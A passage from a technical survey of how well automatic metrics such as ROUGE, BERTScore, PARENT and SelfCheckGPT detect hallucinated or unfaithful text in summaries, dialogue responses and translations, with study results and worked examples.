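An unfaithful summary usually stays on its source's topic, so it is more like the sentence saying that the bridge was opened (output C) than the detached sentence about friendly staff (output B). Output C scores highly on both n-gram overlap and embedding similarity, so we would expect both metrics to agree poorly with people who check summaries for faithfulness. Most studies find poor agreement, but a few report strong agreement. The conflict is due more to differences in study design than to the metrics.

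### One-sentence summaries of BBC articles

Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles that uses each article's introductory sentence, written by a journalist, as the reference summary. They took summaries of these articles from four systems. PTGEN is a recurrent network that can copy words directly from the article, and TCONVS2S is a convolutional network that also receives the article's topics. TRANS2S and BERTS2S share a transformer design, but TRANS2S started from random weights and BERTS2S from BERT's pretrained weights. Three annotators highlighted the unsupported words in the resulting 2,000 summaries and the 500 journalists' sentences.

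The rates below are cautious, because a summary counts as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common.

| Summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| TCONVS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| TRANS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| BERTS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 0.38 | 0.79 |
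| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | – | – |

The journalists' sentences contained hallucinations 76.9% of the time, more often than those of two of the systems. Journalists often add true details that aren't in the article, and these count as extrinsic hallucinations. Their low rate of intrinsic hallucinations shows that they seldom distorted what the article said. But most of these reference sentences are still unfaithful to the article, so a summary's similarity to them is a poor sign that it is faithful.

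ROUGE-1 and BERTScore rank the four systems in the same order. Both put BERTS2S, the most faithful system, first. But they put TRANS2S, the least faithful, second and PTGEN, the second most faithful, last, though the differences in both scores among the three weaker systems are not statistically significant. Scores for individual summaries can be more misleading. For an article about Zac Goldsmith, PTGEN generated a summary in which a nonexistent UKIP leader, Nigel Goldsmith, was elected mayor of London. That summary's ROUGE-1 was 0.46, well above the best system's average.

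The next table gives the size of each measure's Spearman correlation with the human labels.

| Measure | Faithfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| Incoherence, marked by people | 0.067 | 0.082 |
| Repetition, marked by people | 0.064 | 0.075 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

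Embedding similarity agreed with human judgements no better than word overlap did here. BERTScore and ROUGE-1 each accounted for about 4% of the variation in those judgements (the squared correlation), compared with 19% for the entailment model. The entailment model may have done better partly because it compared the summary with the article, whereas the other two compared it with the reference.

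The repetition and incoherence rows come from a separate task in which annotators saw only the summary. The near-zero values in these rows are direct evidence that a reader can't judge faithfulness from how well a summary reads.

The question-answering score did worst, partly because its questions came from the summaries. In one TCONVS2S summary, a coal mine had collapsed because of the loss of a coal mine. One question based on this summary was what type of mine had collapsed. The article supplies the answer "coal", so the summary passed despite being nonsensical.

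Maynez and colleagues also used the entailment model to select one of the four systems' summaries for each article. The share of faithful summaries rose to 31.5%, from 26.9% for BERTS2S alone. ROUGE-1 fell from 0.38 to 0.36, so a developer who relied on ROUGE would have rejected the improvement.

### How much the summaries copy

XSum is an extreme case because its summaries reuse so little of the article's wording. Systems trained on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with bullet-point highlights, copy much more. *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) evaluated 13 systems on 100 of those articles. Five judges rated each summary for relevance, fluency, coherence and consistency, the paper's term for faithfulness.

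On single summaries, ROUGE-1 had a Pearson correlation of 0.08 with consistency, and ROUGE-L had 0.07. Extra references didn't raise the ROUGE-1 correlation, which was 0.02 with five references and 0.03 with ten. The correlation with relevance, which is much closer to what ROUGE was designed to measure, was no higher, at 0.07. These results show that ROUGE is a poor guide to single summaries in general, and give little evidence about faithfulness in particular.

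Agreement was better when Kryściński and colleagues compared how ROUGE and the judges ranked the systems. Kendall's coefficient for consistency was about 0.3 for the ten systems that paraphrase and nearly 0.5 for the three that copy whole passages, though three systems are very few. The coefficients for fluency and coherence were almost the same, so the judges may have been rating an overall impression.

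They also checked 200 summaries from paraphrasing systems by hand and found factual errors in 60. One article described how a teacher, Brady Olson, took down a gunman at his school. The summary said, in words taken nearly all from the article, that Olson "opened fire on Monday morning".

Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, tested the effect of copying more directly by running the same metrics on both CNN/DailyMail and XSum. They measured copying by the share of an output's 3-grams that do not occur in the source. This share was between 7% and 23% for systems trained on CNN/DailyMail and above 90% for those trained on XSum. It depended far more on the training data than on the system's design. PTGEN, for example, had 7% new 3-grams when trained on CNN/DailyMail and 91% when trained on XSum.

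Annotators then judged individual sentences, leaving out any that a system had copied unchanged. Depending on the system, they judged 64% to 95% of sentences faithful on CNN/DailyMail and 39% to 61% on XSum.

Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, studied much longer sources, namely scientific papers and US government reports that average more than 6,000 tokens. For each collection, three annotators checked 204 summaries sentence by sentence. A summary's score was the share of its sentences that the source supported. The table gives Pearson correlations with faithfulness from both studies.

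| Texts | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, 748 sentences | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| XSum, 286 sentences | −0.07 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Scientific papers, 204 summaries | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.09 |
| Government reports, 204 summaries | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.00 |

Durmus and colleagues compared each output sentence with the source, so how well overlap detects errors depends on how much the system copies. If it copies most of its words, an invented detail shows up as a word missing from the source, but if it rewords nearly everything, faithful and unfaithful sentences both have little overlap and can't be told apart this way. BERTScore should handle rewording better. Its correlation of 0.10 on XSum is higher than those of the overlap scores, but with 286 sentences it is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

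On long documents, ROUGE-1 correlated with relevance, which it was designed to measure, at 0.29 for the scientific papers and 0.53 for the government reports. Its correlations with faithfulness were slightly negative, possibly because of the choice of systems. Half of the 12 systems received only the source sentences that would maximise ROUGE. Their summaries were more relevant but often less faithful, and Koh and colleagues suspect that the disjointed input led the systems to make more factual errors.

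Question-answering and entailment metrics were just as unstable as overlap and embedding metrics. On XSum, Durmus and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 for their own question-answering metric and −0.06 for an entailment model, whereas Maynez and colleagues had found the opposite order on the same collection. On long documents, neither that question-answering metric nor an entailment model applied to the whole document had a correlation above 0.06. The specific model and how it was applied evidently mattered more than the type of metric.

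### Differences between systems can inflate a correlation

By contrast, Rennard, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *FREDSum*, report a correlation of 0.64 with faithfulness for both ROUGE-L and BERTScore. Their texts are French political debates, mostly televised, which they split by topic. People rated summaries of 50 debates on a scale of 1 to 5. BARThez, an older French model, had an average faithfulness rating of 1.80, and 48 of its 50 summaries contained hallucinations. Open Assistant averaged 2.61, with hallucinations in 40 summaries, and ChatGPT averaged 4.50, with hallucinations in 19.

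Such large gaps between systems can produce a high correlation on their own. Suppose a weak system has four summaries, one for each combination of a ROUGE score of 0.1 or 0.2 and a faithfulness rating of 1 or 2. A strong system also has four, with scores of 0.3 or 0.4 and ratings of 4 or 5. The correlation between ROUGE and faithfulness is zero within each system but 0.85 over all eight summaries, because the strong system is better on both measures.

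BERTScore ranks the three French-language systems in the same order as the human ratings. Rennard and colleagues don't say whether they averaged the scores per system before correlating them. If they did, the correlation of 0.64 would be based on only three points. Both metrics had a slightly higher correlation, 0.69, with how informative the summaries were, so they may have been measuring general quality. The references probably helped too, since at most two of the 50 in each human-written set contained a hallucination. The 0.64 correlation is good evidence that these metrics can tell a very bad summariser from a good one, but weak evidence that they can find the 19 hallucinated summaries among ChatGPT's 50.

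A study of extractive summaries, which consist entirely of passages copied from the source, shows how much the choice of systems matters. Copied sentences can mislead when they lose their context. In an article about Mount Everest, one sentence says that most climbers fail to reach the top, and the next says that they leave their trash behind. A third begins "That's why" and describes an Indian army team's plan to collect the waste. One summary dropped the sentence about trash, so the clean-up seemed to follow from the climbers' failure.

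In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) looked for five such problems in 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 systems from 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. They found at least one problem in 30.3% of them. The most common was a word such as "he" or "that" with nothing clear to refer to (15.4%), followed by a connective such as "but" that was missing one of the parts it should connect (10.7%). Only about 5% had errors that made the text false by linking the wrong things, as in the Everest example.

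In the next table, a positive Pearson correlation means that the metric gives better scores to summaries with fewer problems.

| Metric | Over 1,600 summaries | Over 16 system averages |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | −0.04 | −0.71 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| FactCC, an entailment model | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| QuestEval, a question-answering metric | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| ExtEval, built for these problems | 0.54 | 0.96 |

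BERTScore was the best existing metric for single summaries, though its comparison with ROUGE-2 was uneven because BERTScore used the source and ROUGE-2 used the reference. But plain word overlap with the source would have been useless here, because every word of an extractive summary occurs in the source and all 1,600 summaries would have had perfect precision. BERT's embedding of "that" in "That's why", however, can change when the neighbouring words do. Zhang, Wan and Bansal suggest that this is how BERTScore detects the broken links. If so, contextual embeddings have a real advantage over word counts, though possibly a narrow one. On summaries by four extractive systems from another collection, BERTScore's correlation with expert ratings of faithfulness was only 0.13.

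ROUGE-2's correlation of −0.71 comes entirely from two of the 16 systems. Both are oracles, which have access to the reference and pick the passages that give the highest ROUGE. They had by far the best ROUGE-2 and the most problems, averaging 0.63 and 1.04 per summary, compared with 0.05 for a system that takes the first three sentences of the article. When the correlations are recalculated from the published averages of the other 14 systems, ROUGE-2's rises to about 0.75 and BERTScore's falls from 0.74 to about 0.5. Among systems that someone could use in practice, ROUGE-2 therefore ranked faithfulness at least as well as BERTScore. Fourteen systems are too few to establish which metric is better, but the recalculation shows that a correlation over system averages can change sign with the choice of systems.

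The same caution applies to *LLM-ReSum* (2026), which compares 14 metrics on seven datasets. ROUGE-L reached a Kendall correlation of 0.55 on a collection of news summaries but failed on long documents. SummaC, which applies an entailment model to individual sentences, reached 0.70 with factual consistency on scientific papers, although Koh and colleagues had measured a Pearson correlation of only 0.32 on summaries of that type. One score from a language model reached exactly 1.0 on patent summaries. A metric is very unlikely to rank many individual summaries perfectly, so the paper's figures are probably correlations between system averages. If so, they are more useful for choosing a summariser than for flagging bad summaries.

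### Responses in dialogue

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, a chatbot receives the conversation so far and a passage of text, and its response must be true to the passage. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested six groups of metrics on such responses and on question answering:

- word overlap: ROUGE-L and BLEU with the reference, and Knowledge-F1 with the source passage
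- embedding similarity: BERTScore with the reference, and Knowledge-BERTScore with the source passage
- UniEval, a trained evaluator with separate scores for consistency and groundedness
- Q², which generates questions from the response and compares the answers
- two yes-or-no classifiers: Critic, an entailment model trained on dialogue, and GPT-4o mini as a language-model judge
- an ensemble that combines five of these scores

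The human labels came from two existing collections. Begin has responses from four older systems in three sets of conversations: CMU-DoG, Topical-Chat and Wizard of Wikipedia. HaluEval pairs correct responses with hallucinated ones that ChatGPT generated, and Kulkarni and colleagues sampled equal numbers of each.

The table gives weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for detecting hallucinations and for recognising good responses, weighted by how common each kind of response is. The last column gives the score of a detector that labels every response a hallucination.

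| Responses | Critic | GPT-4o mini | UniEval consistency | Knowledge-BERTScore | Q² | Ensemble | Always "hallucination" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-DoG | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| HaluEval dialogue | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
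| HaluEval questions | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.33 |

On all three Begin sets, Knowledge-BERTScore and UniEval's consistency score did exactly as well as flagging every response as a hallucination, because they flagged nearly all of them. Knowledge-BERTScore flagged 3,600 of the 3,601 responses from Wizard of Wikipedia. A weighted F1 of 0.75 on CMU-DoG looks good only because about 83% of the responses there are hallucinations. Flagging every response gives a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 1 for hallucinations, so the F1 is 0.91 for hallucinations and 0 for good responses. Weighting these by each class's share of the responses gives 0.83 × 0.91, or about 0.75.

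Kulkarni and colleagues chose each metric's threshold to maximise weighted F1, so apparently no threshold on Knowledge-BERTScore separated good responses from bad ones well enough to beat flagging every response. On Topical-Chat, no metric clearly beat giving every response the same label, and GPT-4o mini scored slightly below that baseline.

In their main comparison, they use the area under the precision-recall curve for the metrics with graded scores and take 0.50 as the level of random guessing. That level is correct for the balanced HaluEval sets, but on CMU-DoG it would be about 0.83 for detecting hallucinations, so Knowledge-BERTScore's 0.70 there may be no better than chance.

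No metric did well on every set. Critic did well on Begin, which resembles its training data, but only about as well as guessing on HaluEval. Knowledge-BERTScore did much better on questions than on dialogue, perhaps because a dialogue response also contains opinions and small talk that match nothing in the passage. GPT-4o mini had the best average, 0.74, but newer judge models are far more capable. The comparison gives no agreement figures for ROUGE or BLEU, so it can't show whether embedding similarity beats n-gram overlap in dialogue.

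Correlations between the metrics' scores were also mostly weak, and UniEval's consistency score had a moderate negative correlation with the GPT-4o mini judge on Begin. Knowledge-BERTScore and the consistency score were right on the same responses more than 80% of the time on CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat, but only because both flagged nearly every response as a hallucination, and most were.

Kulkarni and colleagues then scored new outputs from 37 language models with between 125 million and 70 billion parameters. These outputs have no human labels, so they show only how conclusions depend on the metric. On the question-answering set TruthfulQA, model size had a statistically significant effect on ROUGE-L but not on BERTScore. The Gemma models often declined to answer. These refusals scored well on Critic and the language-model judge. They scored poorly on Knowledge-BERTScore because they share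 little with a correct answer, so tuning a chatbot on that metric would train it to guess.

### How far people agree

Human labels contain errors, which limit how well any metric can agree with them. Maynez and colleagues measured word-by-word agreement between annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was between 0.67 and 0.73 for marking hallucinations, depending on the system. It was about 0.9 for deciding whether hallucinated claims were true, when annotators could look things up.

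Longer sources make labelling harder. Koh and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.52, with 84% of labels matching the majority. They cite an earlier study of short news articles that reported 0.58 and 91%.

One can estimate the limit this sets. If one annotator's labels have reliability κ, the average of k annotators has reliability

R = kκ / [1 + (k − 1)κ]

and even a metric that measured true faithfulness perfectly would have a correlation of only √R with the average label. Treating kappa as the reliability, three annotators and κ = 0.52 give R = 0.76 and a limit of 0.87. Noise in the labels therefore can't explain why ROUGE and BERTScore had correlations near zero on those documents.

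Noise may explain more of the low correlations in Durmus and colleagues' work, which reports agreement only as the share of annotators who chose the majority label. On XSum this share was 70% to 72%. If five people judged each sentence, as in the preceding grammar check, coin tosses would give 69%. Their own metric still reached a correlation of 0.26, so the labels must contain some information, but the low correlations on XSum are weak evidence against the other metrics.

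How much annotators disagree also depends on the kind of error. In the study of extractive summaries, two annotators could discuss and settle whether a pronoun had lost its referent. For the vaguer category of "other misleading information", they flagged 149 summaries between them but both flagged only 79, even after each had seen the other's reasons.

People can also agree on a label that is too lenient. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examines four benchmarks that define a summary as unfaithful if any sentence in it is. The human labels for whole summaries behaved more like an average over sentences. Under the strict definition, a summary with one false sentence in ten is unfaithful, but an annotator who averages will rate it nearly perfect. Overlap and embedding scores are averages over words, so they probably look better against lenient labels than they would against strict ones.

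Annotators also miss errors when they label single sentences. In one case, they accepted a sentence about Resolution 20-0386 although the source refers to Resolution 21-0386. All five language-model judges in the study flagged the sentence. A metric that caught this error would score lower because its result differs from the human label.

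## The need for reference texts, and what happens when they are missing or unfaithful

BLEU, ROUGE, chrF, Google's GLEU, BVSS, COMET and the usual form of BERTScore all need a reference for every output they score. In translation, the references come from a parallel corpus, which matches sentences in one language with their translations in another. Summarisation datasets pair articles with summaries, and dialogue datasets pair conversations with human replies.

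*On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) notes that writing references is slow and expensive. The cost is easier to justify when many systems share a test set, because the same references can score every later version of a system, while human judges would have to start again after each change. Some researchers avoid the cost by collecting pairs that already exist. For example, WikiBio pairs the fact box of a Wikipedia biography with the article's first sentence, which is cheap, but nobody wrote that sentence to match the box.

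A deployed translation system has no references for new inputs, since a user who already had a good human translation would have little need for a machine one. Developers can use a reference-based metric to choose a system, but users can't use it to tell whether a particular translation is detached from its source.

### When the reference says more than the source

Even when a reference exists, similarity to it measures faithfulness only indirectly. A high score is evidence of faithfulness only if the source supports everything in the reference. A low score is evidence of unfaithfulness only if the references cover all the acceptable wordings and choices of detail.

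Suppose a source reports only that a bridge closed on Monday after a flood, but the reference is "the bridge was closed on monday for emergency repairs", which adds repairs that are not in the source.

| Output | Supported by the source? | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the bridge was closed on monday for emergency repairs | no | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the bridge was closed on monday | yes | 0.80 | 0.77 |
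| the bridge was closed on monday after the flood | yes | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The output with the invented repairs gets a perfect score, and the most complete faithful output scores lowest. Using embeddings doesn't fix this, because any similarity metric gives its top score to an output identical to the reference.

A real biography shows the same problem in a milder form. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) uses the WikiBio entry for Michael Dahlquist. His fact box gives his dates, his birthplace (Seattle) and his occupation (drummer). The reference adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm, which the box doesn't mention. Dhingra and colleagues wrote three possible outputs that all give his name and dates but end differently.

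| Ending of the output | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead (false) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| a drummer | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| a drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the false output first because that output shares the words "in the" and "band" with the reference. ROUGE ranks the most informative true output last. PARENT, the metric the paper proposes, ranks the three correctly because it also compares each output with the fact box.

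Dhingra and colleagues consider it unlikely that a system would invent exactly the same detail as the reference. That is reasonable for a rare name such as Silkworm, but less so for stock phrases. If the training references often add "for emergency repairs" without support from the source, a system can learn to add it too. Ji and colleagues list such mismatches between source and reference among the causes of hallucination. When the test references come from the same collection, the metric then rewards the system for adding the unsupported phrase.

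Unfaithful references are common. In XSum, 76.9% of the journalists' summaries contained hallucinations. Crowd workers found extra information in 62% of the WikiBio references they checked, although their agreement was only fair (kappa 0.30). *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (2022), an audit of three dialogue collections, suggests that human replies might contain hallucinations because of careless data collection and instructions that favour informative replies over faithful ones. Some divergence is also legitimate, because people add opinions and small talk to a conversation.

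People may prefer a system's text to the reference. Dhingra and colleagues showed workers a WikiBio table with two texts and asked which was the better summary, counting any added information as a fault even if it was true. On a scale based on these choices, the best type of system scored 0.40 and the references 0.20.

References that diverge from their sources can also hide improvements in faithfulness. *RHO (ρ)* (2022) describes a method for making a chatbot's replies more faithful. The full version had the best scores on metrics designed to detect hallucination but slightly lower scores on the usual overlap metrics. The paper attributes the lower scores to some references in the dataset not matching their sources, so that making a reply more faithful also makes it less similar to the reference.

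Ji and colleagues describe a procedure for repairing unfaithful references, in which annotators delete unsupported phrases, replace pronouns and other wording that depends on missing context, and then smooth the grammar. Annotators can also write new references from scratch, but these may be less varied than natural text. Automatic filters that drop whole source-reference pairs take less work, but they also discard faithful wording, because often only part of a reference is unfaithful.

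### What extra references repair

Extra references help when a faithful output is worded differently from the first reference. Suppose a second reference for the bridge is "the bridge was closed on monday after the flood". If the metric uses the best match, the faithful output's ROUGE-1 rises from 0.67 to 1.00, but the output with the invented repairs keeps its score of 1.00. Averaging over the two references instead gives both outputs 0.83, so they are still tied.

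Adding references can keep a faithful output from scoring low, but it can't keep an invention from scoring high if one of the references contains it. When a metric uses only the best-matching reference, a new reference can raise an output's score but never lower it, so adding an unfaithful one can help a hallucination score well. The references can also never be complete, since covering every possible output is, according to Ji and colleagues, too expensive and almost impossible.

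Removing the unfaithful references doesn't solve this either. Dhingra and colleagues tested metrics on WikiBio examples whose references contained only supported information. When they compared similar systems, BLEU agreed with human judgements least on these examples. The faithful references tended to leave out much of the table, so BLEU penalised systems that correctly included more of it.

### PARENT: checking the table as well

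PARENT (precision and recall of entailed n-grams from the table) credits an output for an n-gram if the reference or the table supports it. In the simplest version, the table's support for an n-gram g, written w(g), is the share of g's words that occur anywhere in the table. With Dahlquist's table, "Seattle drummer" gets 1 and "Seattle band" gets 0.5.

Let c(g) be the number of times g occurs in the output, r(g) the number of times it occurs in the reference, and m(g) the smaller of the two. For n-grams of one length,

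precision = Σ [m(g) + (c(g) − m(g)) · w(g)] / Σ c(g)

reference recall = Σ m(g) · w(g) / Σ r(g) · w(g)

The precision formula gives full credit to an n-gram that matches the reference and a credit of w(g) to any other. The recall formula gives little weight to parts of the reference that the table doesn't support, so omitting "Silkworm" lowers recall only slightly. PARENT takes the geometric mean of each quantity over n-gram lengths 1 to 4.

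It also measures table recall, the average share of each table entry's words that the output contains in the right order. The two kinds of recall combine as

recall = (reference recall)^(1−λ) · (table recall)^λ

where λ sets the weight of the table. The final score is the F1 of precision and recall.

PARENT still ranks the two outputs in the bridge example in the wrong order, because it gives full credit for anything in the reference. Suppose the source is a table with the entries "bridge", "closed", "monday" and "flood". With single words only, and λ set to 0.25 by the paper's rule of thumb, the output with the invented repairs scores 0.96 and the complete faithful output scores 0.88. This gap is much smaller than ROUGE-1's.

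Dhingra and colleagues tested PARENT on 1,100 WikiBio tables. One comparison covered four very different kinds of system, and the other covered 13 settings of a single system. All 13 settings produced fluent text, which differed mainly in how many facts it included and how accurate they were. The table gives Pearson correlations between each metric's averages and the human preferences.

| Metric | Four kinds of system | 13 settings of one system |
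|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.52 | −0.59 |
| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| BLEU with the table as an extra reference | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| PARENT, word-overlap version | 0.91 | 0.76 |

The second comparison is closer to a test of faithfulness, and a developer who relied on ROUGE in that comparison would tend to choose a worse setting. PARENT's average over the two columns is 0.84, but it falls to 0.17 without the weights w(g) and to 0.33 without table recall, so both checks against the table matter.

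PARENT was much weaker on single outputs. When workers chose between two texts for the same table, its better version agreed with their choice 61% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% for guessing. Only one worker judged each pair, so noise in the labels explains part of the low agreement. The workers also considered naturalness and informativeness, so none of these figures measures faithfulness alone.

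The method suits tables because their entries often reappear word for word in a description. *ToTTo* (2020) adapts it to a narrower task by counting only the cells that a user has highlighted in table recall. PARENT-T, a later variant described by Ji and colleagues, uses only the table, so it no longer rewards text for repeating inventions in the reference. But neither variant can match a German source with an English output, and both would also have trouble with a heavily paraphrased article.

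### Scoring against the source alone

In dialogue, Knowledge-F1 replaces the reference with the passage that a person used when writing the reply. If a chatbot's reply has n words, the passage has k, and they share m,

Knowledge-F1 = 2m / (n + k)

*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) used it to compare chatbots built on BART, a pretrained text generator, with and without Wikipedia search. RAG-Token and FiD-RAG are two ways of combining the search results. The researchers also labelled 100 replies from each chatbot for factual errors.

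| Chatbot | F1 with the human reply | Knowledge-F1 | Replies with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART without search | 18.7 | 15.0 | 68.2% |
| RAG-Token | 21.7 | 20.8 | 17.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 20.4 | 27.8 | 7.9% |

Knowledge-F1 ranks the three chatbots in the same order as the human labels, while ordinary F1 puts RAG-Token first. Giving RAG-Token 25 documents instead of five raised ordinary F1 but lowered Knowledge-F1, and hallucinations rose to 21.5%. This evidence covers only a few systems, but it consistently favors Knowledge-F1.

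However, a higher Knowledge-F1 score doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful reply. On Wizard of Wikipedia, a chatbot that repeated the whole passage would score 100, while the human replies scored 35.9. On CMU-DoG, the human replies scored 5.2, while BART scored 6.6 without being given any passage. Knowledge-F1 also still requires annotation, though of a different kind, because someone must have recorded which passage the person used. A deployed chatbot could compare its reply with the passages it retrieved, but this would not show whether it had retrieved the right ones.

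Summaries pose a different problem because the source is much longer than the output. If all 20 words of a summary occur in a 400-word article, ROUGE-1 F1 is 2 × 20 / 420, or 0.095. Adding ten words of invented detail, none of which occur in the article, lowers the score only to 2 × 20 / 430, or 0.093, because the article's length makes up nearly all of the denominator.

Koto and colleagues avoid this in FFCI by matching sentences. For each sentence t of the summary Y, they compute a metric M against every sentence s of the source X and average the n highest scores:

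faithfulness = (1/|Y|) Σₜ [average of the n highest M(t, s) for s in X]

Here |Y| is the number of sentences in the summary. Using several source sentences makes sense because a summary sentence may combine facts from different places. They used the best two for ROUGE and the best three for BERTScore, and tested the scores on the 2,000 XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labelled. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human labels.

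| Metric | Against the reference | Against the whole article | Against the best-matching sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.36 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| BERTScore, standard layer | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.18 |
| BERTScore, chosen layer | – | – | 0.48 |

Changing only the text that ROUGE-1 compares the summary with nearly doubled its correlation. ROUGE-1 then beat QAGS, which had a correlation of 0.25. QAGS generates questions from the summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers. Question answering also takes far more computation. Koto and colleagues estimate that it would mean generating about 229,800 questions and answers for the CNN/DailyMail test set.

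BERTScore's result depends heavily on which layer of the language model supplies the embeddings. With the layer usually recommended for translation, it did worse than ROUGE. The 0.48 comes from a search through the layers of 19 models that used the same summaries for searching and testing, so it is probably somewhat too high for new data. Embeddings can beat word overlap here, but a user who accepts the default settings may get the opposite result.

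Sentence matching would probably still give a high score to a false statement built from the article's words, such as the summary's claim that the teacher Brady Olson "opened fire".

### Comparing several outputs for the same prompt

When a chatbot answers from memory, there may be neither a reference nor a source. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares the answer with other answers the model generates from the same prompt. The method assumes that facts the model learned in training will recur across these answers, while invented details will vary.

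One version of SelfCheckGPT uses BERTScore. It draws N further answers with some randomness in the choice of words, finds the sentence in each that is most similar to the sentence rᵢ under test, and averages:

suspicion(rᵢ) = 1 − (1/N) Σₙ maxₖ BERTScore(rᵢ, sₙₖ)

Here sₙₖ is sentence k of answer n. A sentence that has a close counterpart in every answer scores near 0.

To test this, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences, of which only 27% were accurate. They drew 20 more answers for each passage. The next table gives Pearson correlations between a passage's average suspicion and its average human label. In the last column, the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article replaces the 20 answers.

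| Way of comparing | With 20 other answers | With the Wikipedia paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Rarest single word | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Entailment model | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Prompted language model | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The single-word method scores a sentence by how often its rarest word appears in the pool of answers. It beat BERTScore, probably because one invented name or date stands out as the rarest word but hardly changes an average over the whole sentence. The method needs many answers, though, because one paragraph is too little text to estimate word frequencies.

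BERTScore performed barely better when given a paragraph of real facts, while the entailment model and the prompted language model both improved. This suggests that the evidence was adequate and that the problem was how BERTScore compared the text with it.

Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, compare the answers with each other as a group:

1. Sample ten answers to a question, put the question in front of each, and compute an embedding e for each one.
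2. Link every pair of answers with a weight wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖² / 2σ²). The weight is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and σ sets how fast it falls.
3. Form the matrix L = D − W, where W holds the weights and the diagonal matrix D holds each answer's total weight.
4. Compute K = exp(−tL), with t = 0.3. This matrix describes how heat would spread through the network of answers in a time t.
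5. Rescale K so that its diagonal sums to 1, find its eigenvalues λᵢ, and compute the entropy −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ.

Ten identical answers give an entropy of 1.30. If five answers agree on one thing and five on another, with no measurable similarity between the groups, the entropy is 2.04. Ten unrelated answers give 2.30. Higher entropy means the answers disagree more, which gives more reason to suspect them.

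EGKE's average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.793 across six older models of about 7 billion parameters and five sets of questions. A similar graph method that uses an entailment model averaged 0.766, and semantic entropy, which uses an entailment model to group answers with the same meaning, averaged 0.792. EGKE's advantage over semantic entropy is therefore speed more than accuracy. The comparison slightly favours EGKE because Sankalpana and colleagues chose σ = 0.1 using the same questions. With σ = 0.2, its average was 0.769. On arithmetic word problems, EGKE scored below semantic entropy for all six models, perhaps because sentence encoders represent numbers poorly.

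Neither SelfCheckGPT nor EGKE can detect an error that the model repeats consistently. In an example from Shuster and colleagues, BART generated 1931 as the birth year of the footballer Thierry Henry, who was born in 1977. If 1931 appeared in all ten of a model's answers, the entropy would be about 1.30, the same as for ten correct answers. Sankalpana and colleagues therefore limit their claim to answers that vary because of model uncertainty. Entropy can also be high without any hallucination when a question has many right answers, such as a request to name a river.

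### The price of dropping references

When a score uses only the source and the output, a system can choose its outputs by searching for the text that scores highest. Deutsch and colleagues tried this with Prism-src, which scores a translation by its probability under a translation model. One German sentence says that a man isn't ill but only has a bad hangover. The word for hangover, "Kater", also means tomcat, and the search produced "he has only one powerful cat". Prism-src scored this at −0.4 and the correct human translation at −1.6, where higher is better.

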